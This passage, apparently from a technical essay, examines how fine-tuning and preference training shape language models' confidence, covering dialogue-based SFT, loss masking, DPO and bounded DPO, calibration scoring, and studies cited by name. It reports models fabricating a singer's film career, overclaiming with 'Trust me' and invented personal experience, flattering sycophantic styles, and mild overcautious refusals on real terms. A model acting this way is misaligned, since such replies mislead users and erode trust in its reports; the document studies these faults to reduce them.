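Small changes to the assistant's turns would introduce one of the three faults. The assistant might ask first about the battery's age, list repairs for every cause instead of asking a question, or announce at the end that the battery had failed.

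A set containing only such dialogues would teach the model to always ask a question first. The set therefore needs a second version of this dialogue, in which the user mentions in the opening message that the laptop shuts down only on battery power. The right first reply is then the best guess, with no question. Because the two opening messages differ only in that fact, the model can't use topic or tone to tell which one calls for a question.

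Another variant continues for two more turns after the best guess. The user reports that the laptop has just shut down while plugged in. The probability that the battery is at fault falls to about 10% and overheating becomes the leading hypothesis, so the assistant should withdraw its earlier guess and ask about heat. Without such cases, the leading hypothesis would always be right, and the model would have no examples of giving one up.

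### Expert, converted and generated dialogues

Experts can write dialogues in which every question has a purpose, but writing them is slow. At twenty minutes each, 22,200 dialogues would take 7,400 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The dialogues may also contain premature closure, since the physicians in the audit by Dubeau and colleagues often accepted unjustified conclusions. Recorded conversations between doctors and patients, such as those in MedDialog, capture how patients talk more realistically, but they also include any bad habits the doctors had.

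A much cheaper method is conversion, in which a language model rewrites material with a known answer, such as an exam question, as a dialogue. In *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make 22,200 doctor-patient dialogues, about 10,200 from MedQA training questions and 12,000 from PubMed articles. They instructed Gemini to keep every detail and add no new information. For exam questions, the dialogue also had to contain the correct answer word for word.

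These rules protect the facts but do little to improve the questions. In a sample dialogue from Liu and colleagues, a pregnant woman says she has had burning on urination "for the past day", and the doctor asks how long it has been going on. The doctor then examines her, reads out the findings, and names nitrofurantoin as the best treatment. The doctor never mentions a second possible diagnosis. Because the prompt requires the correct answer, the exam dialogues also cannot include a doctor who rightly ends by saying that the evidence is insufficient.

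Thirty-two participants, including medical students, rated 79% of the sampled exam dialogues and 74% of the sampled article dialogues as preserving all the essential information. In a preprint with almost the same title, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add that twenty specialists rated 76% of a further sample of 500 as complete and clinically coherent. The first rating measured only whether the dialogues kept the essential information, and at least one absurd dialogue passed. Its source was a report about someone who had died, and the dialogue included all the facts but had the doctor tell the patient that the patient died three months after a swelling appeared.

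A model can generate dialogues for almost any situation without source material, but the dialogues inherit its conversational habits. A model that usually answers at once will tend to write assistants that do the same, unless the prompt specifies which hypotheses are still open and when there is enough evidence to answer. Developers can put such instructions in the generator's prompt and leave them out of the training example. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did this when they told the models writing their example answers that those models had no information about a particular term. The training example contains only the user's question and the assistant's admission that it doesn't know the term.

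### What the training loss measures

During supervised fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to each token of the assistant's replies, given everything before it. The loss measures how far these probabilities fall short of certainty. Write $A$ for the set of assistant turns, $H_t$ for the conversation before turn $t$, $w_{t,i}$ for the $i$-th token of that turn, and $n_t$ for its length. The loss for one dialogue is

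$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in A}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\log p(w_{t,i} \mid H_t, w_{t,1}, \dots, w_{t,i-1}).$$

Suppose the example reply begins with "Does" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.05. The token adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69.

The user's words are part of $H_t$, so the model can use them, but the sum leaves out the user's turns, a practice called masking. Without masking, training would also teach the model to write the user's side of the conversation. In the laptop dialogue, the model would learn to predict that the shutdowns happen only on battery power, which is the fact it is supposed to ask about.

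Masking helps only if each fact is in the right speaker's turn. In the sample dialogue about the pregnant woman, the doctor states her temperature, pulse, blood pressure and the result of a physical examination. These words count towards the loss, so the model learns to write them and might, as a chatbot, report an examination that never took place. The converter could avoid this by having the patient or a nurse supply the findings.

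A developer can also mask some of the assistant's own turns. For example, if the assistant makes an overconfident diagnosis and later corrects it, masking the diagnosis lets the model learn to make the correction without learning to make the mistake.

The loss is summed over tokens, so long replies count more than short ones. If the question about mains power takes 12 tokens and the final answer takes 150, the question supplies only 7% of the terms in the loss, even though much of the dialogue's purpose is to teach the model to choose to ask it. One way to correct this is to give each turn equal weight.

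Direct-answer cases are valuable because they increase how much the model can lower its loss by reading the evidence. Suppose the choice between asking and answering is a single token, and 95% of first replies in the training set are questions. A model that ignores the evidence and always gives asking a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20 on this choice, so reading the evidence can lower the loss by at most 0.20. If half the first replies are direct answers, the lowest average loss without reading the evidence is 0.69, so reading it can lower the loss by more than three times as much. However, a model trained on an even split may ask about half the time when it can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient, even if few real users need a question.

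### Dialogue-Tuning and MuddyMaze

Liu and colleagues applied their method, Dialogue-Tuning, to two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used low-rank adapters and computed the loss only on the doctor's turns. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original exam questions, on the original articles, and on a mixture of the two. They also tested the models without further training.

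The MuddyMaze benchmark gives a model the opening of a medical case, a question about it, the correct answer, and a pool of sentences. Some are evidence from the case, and others may be distractors from unrelated material. The model has to pick the sentences that support the answer and put them in order. In the one-round version, it gives the whole list at once. In the multi-round version, it picks one sentence at a time, and each choice is added to the background information for the next.

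Multi-hop accuracy, the stricter of two scores, is the percentage of positions where the model places the correct sentence. The table shows it for the one-round version, averaged over both models and three levels of distraction.

| Training material | Basic | Advanced | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 20.4 | 23.8 |
| Exam questions | 16.9 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| Exam questions as dialogues | 36.4 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
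| Articles | 34.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Articles as dialogues | 36.7 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Questions and articles | 25.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Both as dialogues | 37.7 | 30.4 | 30.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that training on dialogues beat conventional training by 16.1% in one-round ranking and 4.1% in multi-round ranking. Much of the one-round advantage comes from poor results after training on exam questions. At the basic level, models trained on dialogues made from those questions scored 19.5 points higher than models trained on the questions themselves, but 14 of those points came from the question-trained models scoring below the untrained ones. A model that has just been trained to give one short answer may have trouble producing an ordered list. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also ten to fifty times higher in the exam-question comparison than in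 the article comparison, which may have made the drop larger.

The combined dialogues added 6 to 10 points over no training. This is a useful improvement, but part of it could come from the medical content. The comparison with articles gives a better idea of what the dialogue format contributes, and turning articles into dialogues added only about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

The multi-round gains were smaller. With the most distractors, dialogue training raised Llama's score by 4.06 points, and Qwen scored 3.16 points higher than after training on exam questions. Llama did at least as well when trained on the converted dialogues as when trained on the real conversations in MedDialog. In the one-round test, dialogue training helped Llama more than a prompt to reason step by step. The dialogue-trained models kept or improved their scores on standard medical exams.

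The results were quite different in an early preprint, for which Liu and colleagues converted the material with Llama 3.1-8B and tested three models. Training on exam dialogues beat training on exam questions by only 1.56 points on average in one-round multi-hop accuracy. Training on exam questions raised Llama 3.2-3B's basic score from 28.4% to 31.8%, whereas in the published version it roughly halved that model's score. The preprint's main gains were 9.64% in multi-round ranking and 6.18% with distractors, both measured with the looser score, which counts correct neighbouring pairs. The advantage of dialogues in the published version evidently depends a great deal on the details of training.

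MuddyMaze doesn't directly test any of the three faults. The model has the correct answer from the start, so it can't settle on a wrong one too soon, and it neither asks questions nor states its confidence. The closest it comes to seeking evidence is choosing evidence to support a known answer, which resembles what a doctor does to justify a diagnosis already made. Liu and colleagues compare the task to a quiz in which the answer comes first.

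The scoring adds some doubt because, when an example includes the original case, the correct order of the evidence is the order in which it appears in the case. A model could improve by learning the usual order of case descriptions. At every difficulty, the untrained models also scored higher at the first noise level than with no distractors, so more noise does not always make the task harder.

### Teaching models to admit ignorance

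Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested epistemic overreach more directly with HypoTermInstruct, a dataset published in March 2026. They started from *HypoTermQA* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a model will make up explanations for invented terms. They kept 676 of its 909 terms after searching for each one on Google, Bing and Brave and in a large public collection of training text.

Llama 3.1-405B then wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one, such as how bad publicity affects a company's reputation during an "information cascade flux". In the desired reply, the model explains publicity and says it has no information about the invented term. The set also includes questions with only real terms, which the model should answer normally instead of admitting ignorance.

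GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1-405B wrote the replies. To be accepted, a reply had to mention both terms, acknowledge the invented one as unknown, and not deny that the real one exists. This produced 31,487 replies to 11,151 questions. The training set used one reply for each of 8,961 questions, drawn equally from the three models.

The controls are the strongest part of the study. The control set contained 68,856 examples from seven general instruction datasets. The experimental set was the same size, but HypoTermInstruct replaced about 13% of those examples. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-4B on both sets. They repeated this with 100 random combinations of training settings, for 800 runs in total, so the results are unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of settings.

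The table gives the median change, in percentage points, when HypoTermInstruct replaced part of the general data. The columns show the score on invented terms, FactScore (which checks individual claims in generated text), the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and a safety test.

| Model | Invented terms | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
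| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3-4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3-4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

All the gains on invented terms and FactScore are statistically significant, but only Gemma's gains on invented terms are large. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher medians for the gains on invented terms, 2.2 points for Llama and 26.5 for Gemma.) Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that training spread the new behaviour thinly across Llama's whole adapter but concentrated it in one part of Gemma's. They may be right, but two models are too few to establish why one responds to the training and another barely does.

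Part of the gain may also come from learning the expected form of a reply. The accepted replies always repeated both terms, and the test requires this too, so a model could score better by repeating the terms without getting better at noticing what it doesn't know. The invented terms also tend to sound alike, as in "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", which could help a model recognize them even when the test topics are kept separate from the training topics.

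FactScore is less open to these objections because its questions contain no invented terms. The improvement there was under one point, so the habit transferred only slightly. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel chose one pair of runs for its large difference, so it shows the training at its best. Both models called the singer Liam Payne an actor, but the control model then invented a film career for him, while the other stopped. The control model's biography contained 49 claims and scored 10%, and the other model's contained 12 and scored 83%.

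The side effects were mostly small. The fall in safety was significant only for the base versions. Safety may have fallen because the dataset teaches a model to be as helpful as it can whenever it knows the subject, and contains no refusals of harmful requests. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel expect later safety training to repair this, but they didn't test it.

On questions about real terms, explicit admissions of ignorance rose by 0.10 to 1.84 points, which is mildly overcautious. But fewer replies failed to mention the terms, so the share of substantive answers still rose by 0.87 to 2.33 points.

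These results only cover overclaiming about isolated facts. The models didn't have to compare hypotheses or ask the user where the strange term came from. An assistant could learn to admit that it has never heard of a "flux" and still blame the battery after the first message.

### How imitation goes wrong

A dialogue can teach a model to guess even when the evidence in the dialogue justifies every assistant turn. Suppose the assistant ends by identifying a firmware fault that affects one make of laptop. The writer knows about this fault but the model doesn't, so the model can't learn how the evidence leads to that conclusion. It may instead learn to end with a specific, confident answer.

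*Stick to What You Know* (2026) recommends limiting the facts in fine-tuning examples to those the base model can support, because training on other facts encourages guessing. *PRISM* (2026) keeps the examples but controls how much training raises the model's confidence in tokens that carry facts. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which instruction tuning makes models more informative but less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

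Developers can look for such dialogues before training by giving the original model all the evidence in a dialogue and checking whether it reaches the diagnosis, much as Feng and colleagues did with cases that models had answered too early. If it can't, developers should either remove the dialogue or rewrite the ending so that the assistant admits it can't narrow the cause further. A gentler option, from *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), is to weight each example by how well the model already knows the material.

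A model trained by imitation can also learn to copy questions without learning to judge when they are needed. The loss rewards it for writing the same question as the example, whatever the reason for asking. The model could lower its loss considerably by learning that doctors ask how long a symptom has lasted, even if it never learns to check whether the patient has already said so. This is a realistic concern, since Shaikh and colleagues found no clear improvement in the timing of a model's questions after supervised fine-tuning. Comparing how often the model asks questions in each of the twin dialogues would reveal the problem, because a model that asks by habit will question both users.

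Another weakness is that every assistant turn in the training set follows earlier turns by a careful writer, while in use the model continues from its own turns. If its first question is vague and the user gives a vague reply, the conversation may reach a situation that no training dialogue covers. Suppose each exchange has a 5% chance of causing this and the model never recovers. After ten exchanges, about 40% of conversations would be in unfamiliar situations. Real models sometimes recover, but small errors still have more chances to build up in long conversations. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested for this, because neither study had the trained model hold a conversation.

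One remedy is to let the fine-tuned model talk to test users, find where it goes wrong, and have a writer supply the replies it should have given. The developer then adds those conversations to the training set and trains the model again. The test users should be less cooperative than the man with the laptop. Some should answer "I don't know", contradict themselves, or misread the question. Others should send pressure turns, which demand a definite answer without adding evidence, because a model trained only on patient users has seen no examples of holding back when someone insists.

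## Using preference pairs to penalise unearned confidence

Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model on replies to imitate. In the laptop dialogue, it raises the probability of a reply that names the battery as a best guess. It doesn't mark "Your battery has failed" as a mistake, and may even make that reply more likely, since both replies name the battery.

A preference pair can penalise unearned confidence by marking the more confident reply as worse. Training acts on what differs between the two replies, because anything they share cannot explain the ranking. If they give the same diagnosis, such as a dead battery, and differ only in how firmly they state it, the model learns which level of confidence is preferred. That preference depends on who ranked the replies, and some researchers suspect that raters like confident answers whether or not the evidence supports them.

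### Do raters favour confident wording?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty, and that RLHF thereby trains models into a habit of fluent assertion. In one example, a commercial model gives the exact time in Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it has no access to real-time data. DeVilling likens such replies to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning speech made without concern for whether it is true.

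The examples show that models overclaim, but not that raters caused it. DeVilling claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong reply over a hedged, accurate one, and cites a 2020 paper about training models to summarise text. DeVilling also cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers, but the study didn't check accuracy separately, so the evaluators may have liked the chatbot's confidence, its warmth or the substance of its advice. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) suspects that the same bias causes chatbots to overuse "not X but Y" sentences, but acknowledges that the link to preference training is an inference.

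*Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (Breuch and Ferreira, 2025) cites earlier work which found that both human raters and preference models favour replies that match the user's beliefs over accurate ones. This bias towards agreement is related to a bias towards confidence but is not the same, since a reply can contradict the user very firmly.

Raters can also prefer cautious replies when evidence is uncertain. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 dialogues in which an assistant had some evidence about a user's preferences, such as a liking for savoury food. The annotators chose between replies that handled this evidence in different ways. When the preference was well established, they chose a reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When the evidence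 was uncertain, they chose such a reply only 8.5% of the time, and chose one that asked, confirmed or hedged 82% of the time.

These annotators could see from the dialogue how good the evidence was. A rater who reads that a university dates from 1851 can't tell from the sentence whether the model knew the date or guessed it. Raters of factual answers may therefore reward guessing even if they don't prefer confident answers. Giving them the correct answer and a note on what evidence the model had would help.

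Developers can also test their own raters and reward models by showing them the same answer in firm and cautious wording, both when the evidence is strong and when it is weak. If the firm version wins equally often in both cases, the ranking reflects tone rather than evidence.

### The DPO loss, worked through

To state the DPO loss for one pair, write $x$ for the conversation, $y_w$ for the better reply and $y_l$ for the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before DPO. For each reply, the change in log-probability since training began is

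$$\Delta_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

and the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The changes are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The number $\beta$ sets how much the gap between the two changes counts, and is often set to 0.1.

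| | Change in better reply | Change in worse reply | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better rises, worse falls | +4 | −6 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the better reply has become about 55 times more likely and the worse one about 400 times less likely, as the developer intended. In the third row, the better reply has become about seven times *less* likely. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the gap.

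When both replies become less likely, the lost probability goes to replies outside the pair. The model may then write a vaguer hedge, a refusal, or another overconfident diagnosis in different words. Developers should track the probability of each reply separately instead of watching only the preference loss. They can also add a supervised loss on the better reply, which rises whenever that reply becomes less likely.

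A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a gap of 10 nats lowers the loss only to 0.644, and the gap would have to grow to 100 nats to lower it to 0.313.

The loss also never reaches zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is 0.0067 at a gap of 50 nats, and a wider gap would lower it further. Further training on the same pairs therefore keeps widening the gap, even after the model reliably prefers the better reply.

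### Pairs that differ only in commitment

Suppose the user has said that his laptop shuts down only on battery power, which makes a battery fault about 90% likely. A developer could pair these two replies:

- "The battery is probably at fault, though heat and software can also shut a laptop down."
- "The battery is certainly at fault, though heat and software can also shut a laptop down."

The two replies state the same facts at the same length, and the first is better because some doubt remains. The words "The battery is" come before the difference, so their probabilities are the same in both replies and cancel out of the gap. The loss acts on the choice between "probably" and "certainly" and on the words that follow. It does nothing to keep the shared opening likely, which is another reason to add the supervised loss.

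If every pair favoured the cautious wording, the model could lower its loss by writing "probably" everywhere. The developer therefore needs to pair the same two replies with a second conversation in which the firm one is better. For example, the user might report that a repair shop fitted a new battery, the shutdowns stopped, and they came back when the shop put the old battery in again.

With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the model can reduce its average loss below the initial 0.693 only by responding to the evidence in the conversation. If it instead favours "probably" by 10 nats in every conversation, its loss is 0.313 where caution is right and 1.313 where it is wrong, for an average of 0.813.

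Other differences between the replies can spoil the lesson:

- **Correctness.** If the firm reply always turns out to be false, the model may learn facts about laptops instead of learning about commitment. Some rejected replies should be lucky guesses, such as blaming the battery after the first message when the battery is indeed at fault.
- **Length.** Caveats take up space, so the better replies may be longer on average, and the model may simply learn to write more.
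- **Authorship.** If a person writes the better replies and a model writes the worse ones, any quirk of either writer can explain the ranking.

A model trained on pairs that differ in one word could learn to replace "certainly" with "probably" and still tell the user to buy a battery today, so the set also needs pairs that differ in how firmly they recommend an action. Neither kind of pair can establish whether "probably" should mean 70% or 90%, which requires scoring rules.

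### Rejected replies based on common failures

Tone is only one of the three faults, so developers also need rejected replies that fail in other ways if they want to train a model to consider several hypotheses and ask for evidence. The benchmark by Dey and colleagues has a useful list of such failures. At each turn of its conversations, the evidence about a user's preference is established, uncertain or revised (replaced by newer evidence). The benchmark supplies two acceptable replies and two deliberately flawed ones, called foils. The table adapts the seven types of foil to the laptop conversation.

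| Foil type | A rejected reply about the laptop |
|---|---|
| Epistemic overreach | Says after the first message that the battery has failed |
| Failure to probe | Lists repairs for all three causes without asking about mains power |
| Over-probing | Asks another question when no answer could change the repair |
| Staleness | Still blames the battery after a shutdown on mains power |
| Need mismatch | Explains battery chemistry when the user wants to know what to do |
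| Style mismatch | Gives the right diagnosis in jargon to a user who writes plainly |
| Over-personalisation | Brings up the user's love of gaming where it has no bearing on the fault |

The first four are the most useful for reducing premature closure. Failure to probe and over-probing are opposite errors, so including both discourages the model from settling on a fixed number of questions. Staleness covers cases where the model has to give up its leading hypothesis.

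Dey and colleagues built 25,006 turns of conversation in five languages around 250 invented users, and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the models wrote their own replies, they used an acceptable strategy in 83.1% of turns where the user's preference was established, 47.9% where it had been revised and 36.9% where it was uncertain. Most often they acted on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of replies even when the evidence was uncertain.

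The models were much better at choosing a reply than at writing one. When the preference was uncertain, they picked an acceptable candidate 82.4% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so this figure overstates how well they recognised the right strategy. In a second test, Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, and the models carried it out in 95% of turns, so their main difficulty in writing replies was choosing a strategy. Preference training is therefore a plausible remedy, because it can change how often a model uses a skill it already has.

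Human annotators also sorted the models' failures into the seven types. Failure to probe was the most common type when the evidence was uncertain (38.8%), staleness when the user had revised a preference (25.1%), and over-personalisation when the preference was established (31.2%). A developer could sort the failures of the model to be trained in the same way and choose rejected replies in similar proportions, so that the pairs penalise the mistakes that model makes.

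Prompting was not enough, as even the most effective of five methods, putting worked examples in the prompt, raised the use of acceptable strategies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. Dey and colleagues concluded that prompts mostly made the models more cautious in general. Presacan and colleagues found much the same with psychiatric diagnoses.

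Training four smaller models worked better. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several replies to the same prompt and favours the better ones, beat both SFT and DPO in almost every comparison and raised the average use of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward based on the model's internal activations. A small classifier estimated from the first eight tokens of a reply which strategy the model was following, and the reward was higher when this estimate matched people's choices in the same situation. With this reward, the average rose to 65.5%.

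Those results concern the choice between acting, asking and hedging. They are weak evidence about factual correctness, because the models could only be right or wrong about what the user liked. Language models also wrote the conversations and judged most of the replies, although the judges agreed well with human annotators (kappa 0.78).

### Confident errors after preference training

Preference training can also make a model more certain of its mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

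The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. Mistral-7B went from 97 to 1,366. Of the answers it gave at least 95% probability, 4% were wrong before tuning and 25% were wrong after. Software that accepts any answer above that threshold would be much less reliable with the tuned model.

The chat format and the changed weights both contribute to the increase. In a separate comparison, three tuned models given plain question-and-answer prompts still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Without the chat format, the rise over the base model was about half as large for Mistral, a third as large for Qwen and a seventh as large for Llama. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the weights account for most of the effect.

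Huang and colleagues tested each published stage of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1-8B with openly documented training, to find out which stage of training was responsible. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
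| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

SFT caused the largest proportional rise in confident errors, and DPO caused the largest absolute rise. Confident correct answers also rose, so each stage made the model more confident overall, but its confident answers became somewhat less reliable. Each stage also used different training material, so the table can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference pairs.

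Remedies that don't change the models' weights did little. Prompting the models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors but kept only 65% of its correct answers. With Mistral-7B, the same prompt kept 97% of the correct answers but removed only 8% of the confident errors. Asking again didn't expose most of the errors either. About two thirds of them recurred when Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers with some randomness.

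### Putting a ceiling on the gap

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the DPO loss never reaching zero. Even when the model doesn't know which of two answers is true, training still rewards it for widening the gap between them. They prove that the loss always favours a wider gap. Their further claim that this makes the model overconfident about facts it doesn't know relies on simplifying assumptions, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

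Their bounded variant replaces the loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bounded}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min[\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l),\, M]\big), \qquad M = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}.$$

Here $H$ is the reference model's entropy, or uncertainty, about the first token of its reply, and $\ln|V|$ is the maximum entropy for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. $M_0$ is 3.8 and $\gamma$ is 1 in the main text, though some appendix experiments use 3.0 and 2. Once $\beta$ times the gap reaches the ceiling $M$, the pair stops changing the weights.

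With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference model whose entropy at the first token is zero, the ceiling allows a gap of up to 38 nats. If the entropy is half its maximum, the ceiling falls to 2.3, which allows a gap of up to 23 nats. The earlier example has a gap of 10 nats, so neither ceiling would affect it.

In practice, the ceiling probably varies less than this. On the test questions, the Mistral model's first-token entropy averaged about 0.9 out of a possible 10.4, which would put the ceiling at about 3.5. In a pilot test with 2,000 questions, there were 153 confident errors with standard DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the default variable ceiling, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a ceiling rather than from varying it.

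The main experiment trained Mistral-7B on preference pairs for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Epoch | Standard DPO, confident errors | Standard DPO, accuracy | Bounded DPO, confident errors | Bounded DPO, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
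| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

Huang and colleagues' headline result is that bounded DPO reduced confident errors by 35.3% relative to standard DPO. This comparison comes from epoch 8, when standard DPO was at its worst, in a long run they describe as a stress test. After ten epochs, the model trained with bounded DPO made 8% fewer confident errors than the starting model. Bounded DPO is therefore better at preventing damage from long training than at removing overconfidence the model already had.

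A comparison after one epoch on 3,000 pairs better reflects ordinary use. It includes SimPO, a related method that drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token, and sets a fixed target margin between the better and worse replies. Calibration error is the average difference between the model's probability and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
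|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.390 |
| Standard DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.378 |
| Bounded DPO | 1,580 | 47.7% | 0.361 |

Bounded DPO did best of the three methods, but the differences were small. It made 61 (about 4%) fewer confident errors than standard DPO, but its calibration error was slightly higher than with no preference training. SimPO did worst on all three measures. Bounded DPO also beat standard DPO with another preference dataset and with a Llama model, but not with Qwen3-8B.

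Some of the paper's tables are inconsistent. The main results show accuracy falling after instruction tuning in all five families, from 52.3% to 41.6% for Mistral-7B, but a breakdown in the appendix shows it rising on both sets of questions. The tuned Mistral model makes 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another. The direction of the main finding is the same throughout, but the exact multiples are uncertain.

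"Confidence" in these experiments meant token probability, not tone. The prompts asked for only a name, so the models had no room to hedge or to sound authoritative. DeVilling explains that the difference matters because a model may be only 60% sure who built the first practical steam engine and still write "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." If bounded training lowered the probability of a wrong name from 0.97 to 0.90, a program that filters answers by probability could catch the error, but the user would read the same sentence. Part of the harm from ten epochs of standard DPO was in the answers themselves, since the model got more of them wrong overall.

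The pairs came from general-purpose preference datasets that were not designed to penalise overreach. It would be natural to combine bounded DPO with pairs whose responses differ only in how firmly they commit to an answer, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

### A small experiment with authoritative preferences

Breuch and Ferreira, two Stanford students, trained a model to prefer authoritative replies, the reverse of what this section recommends. Their course project used Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and on three altered versions in which Gemma 3-12B wrote new preferred replies in an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic (excessively flattering) style. The rejected replies were unchanged.

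Breuch and Ferreira report that accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.30 after authoritative training. These figures are win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model beat the project's other five models, and small differences in score can change them a lot. The table also gives simple averages of the scores on the five underlying tests.

| Model | Accuracy win rate | Average test score | Average calibration error |
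|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.78 | 0.514 | 0.149 |
| DPO, original preferences | 0.56 | 0.494 | 0.180 |
| DPO, authoritative | 0.30 | 0.488 | 0.170 |
| DPO, persuasive | 0.68 | 0.512 | 0.124 |

The average test score fell by less than three points. Calibration also got worse after authoritative training, but it got even worse after training on the original preferences. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that an authoritative style harms calibration more than ordinary preference data does.

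Even the small differences are hard to attribute to tone. Because Gemma wrote only the preferred replies, the model could lower its loss by imitating any feature of Gemma's writing. Training on the altered datasets also used a much smaller $\beta$ (0.0075 against 0.1) and at most 100 steps, while training on the original dataset ran for two full epochs.

The style did change, as the authoritative model wrote strings of short, confident statements and often repeated itself. A reward model rated its replies better than the untrained base model's in 54% of 50 cases, compared with 82% for the SFT model. This reward model evidently didn't reward an authoritative tone enough to make up for the repetition.

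The persuasive model recommended a piece of software with "Trust me" and claimed to have used it "countless times", which is epistemic overreach. Yet it had a lower calibration error than the SFT model, because the tests compared token probabilities with correct answers and did not measure such claims. A developer who looked only at calibration would have concluded that persuasive training had made the model more honest about its uncertainty.

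## Keeping stated confidence in line with the evidence

A model can avoid a penalty for confident wording by hedging everything. If it says "probably" both when giving the boiling point of water and when diagnosing a faulty laptop, the user can't tell which answer needs checking. Training on preference pairs in which the confident reply is sometimes preferred discourages this, but the pairs only rank one wording above another. To teach a model how sure it should be, developers need a reward that compares its stated confidence with whether its answer was correct.

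A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models with no instruction to hedge did so on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge was a weak warning. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong. If the models had hedged every answer, hedged answers would have been wrong 44% of the time, and the hedges would have added no information.

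### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that states 0.95 gets a score of 0.0025 when it is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong. The table gives the average Brier score for two groups of answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers right 60% of the time | Answers right 95% of the time |
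|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3625 | 0.0475 |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.1700 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

In each column, the honest figure costs least. To see why, write $p$ for the true chance of being right and $q$ for the stated confidence. The average cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

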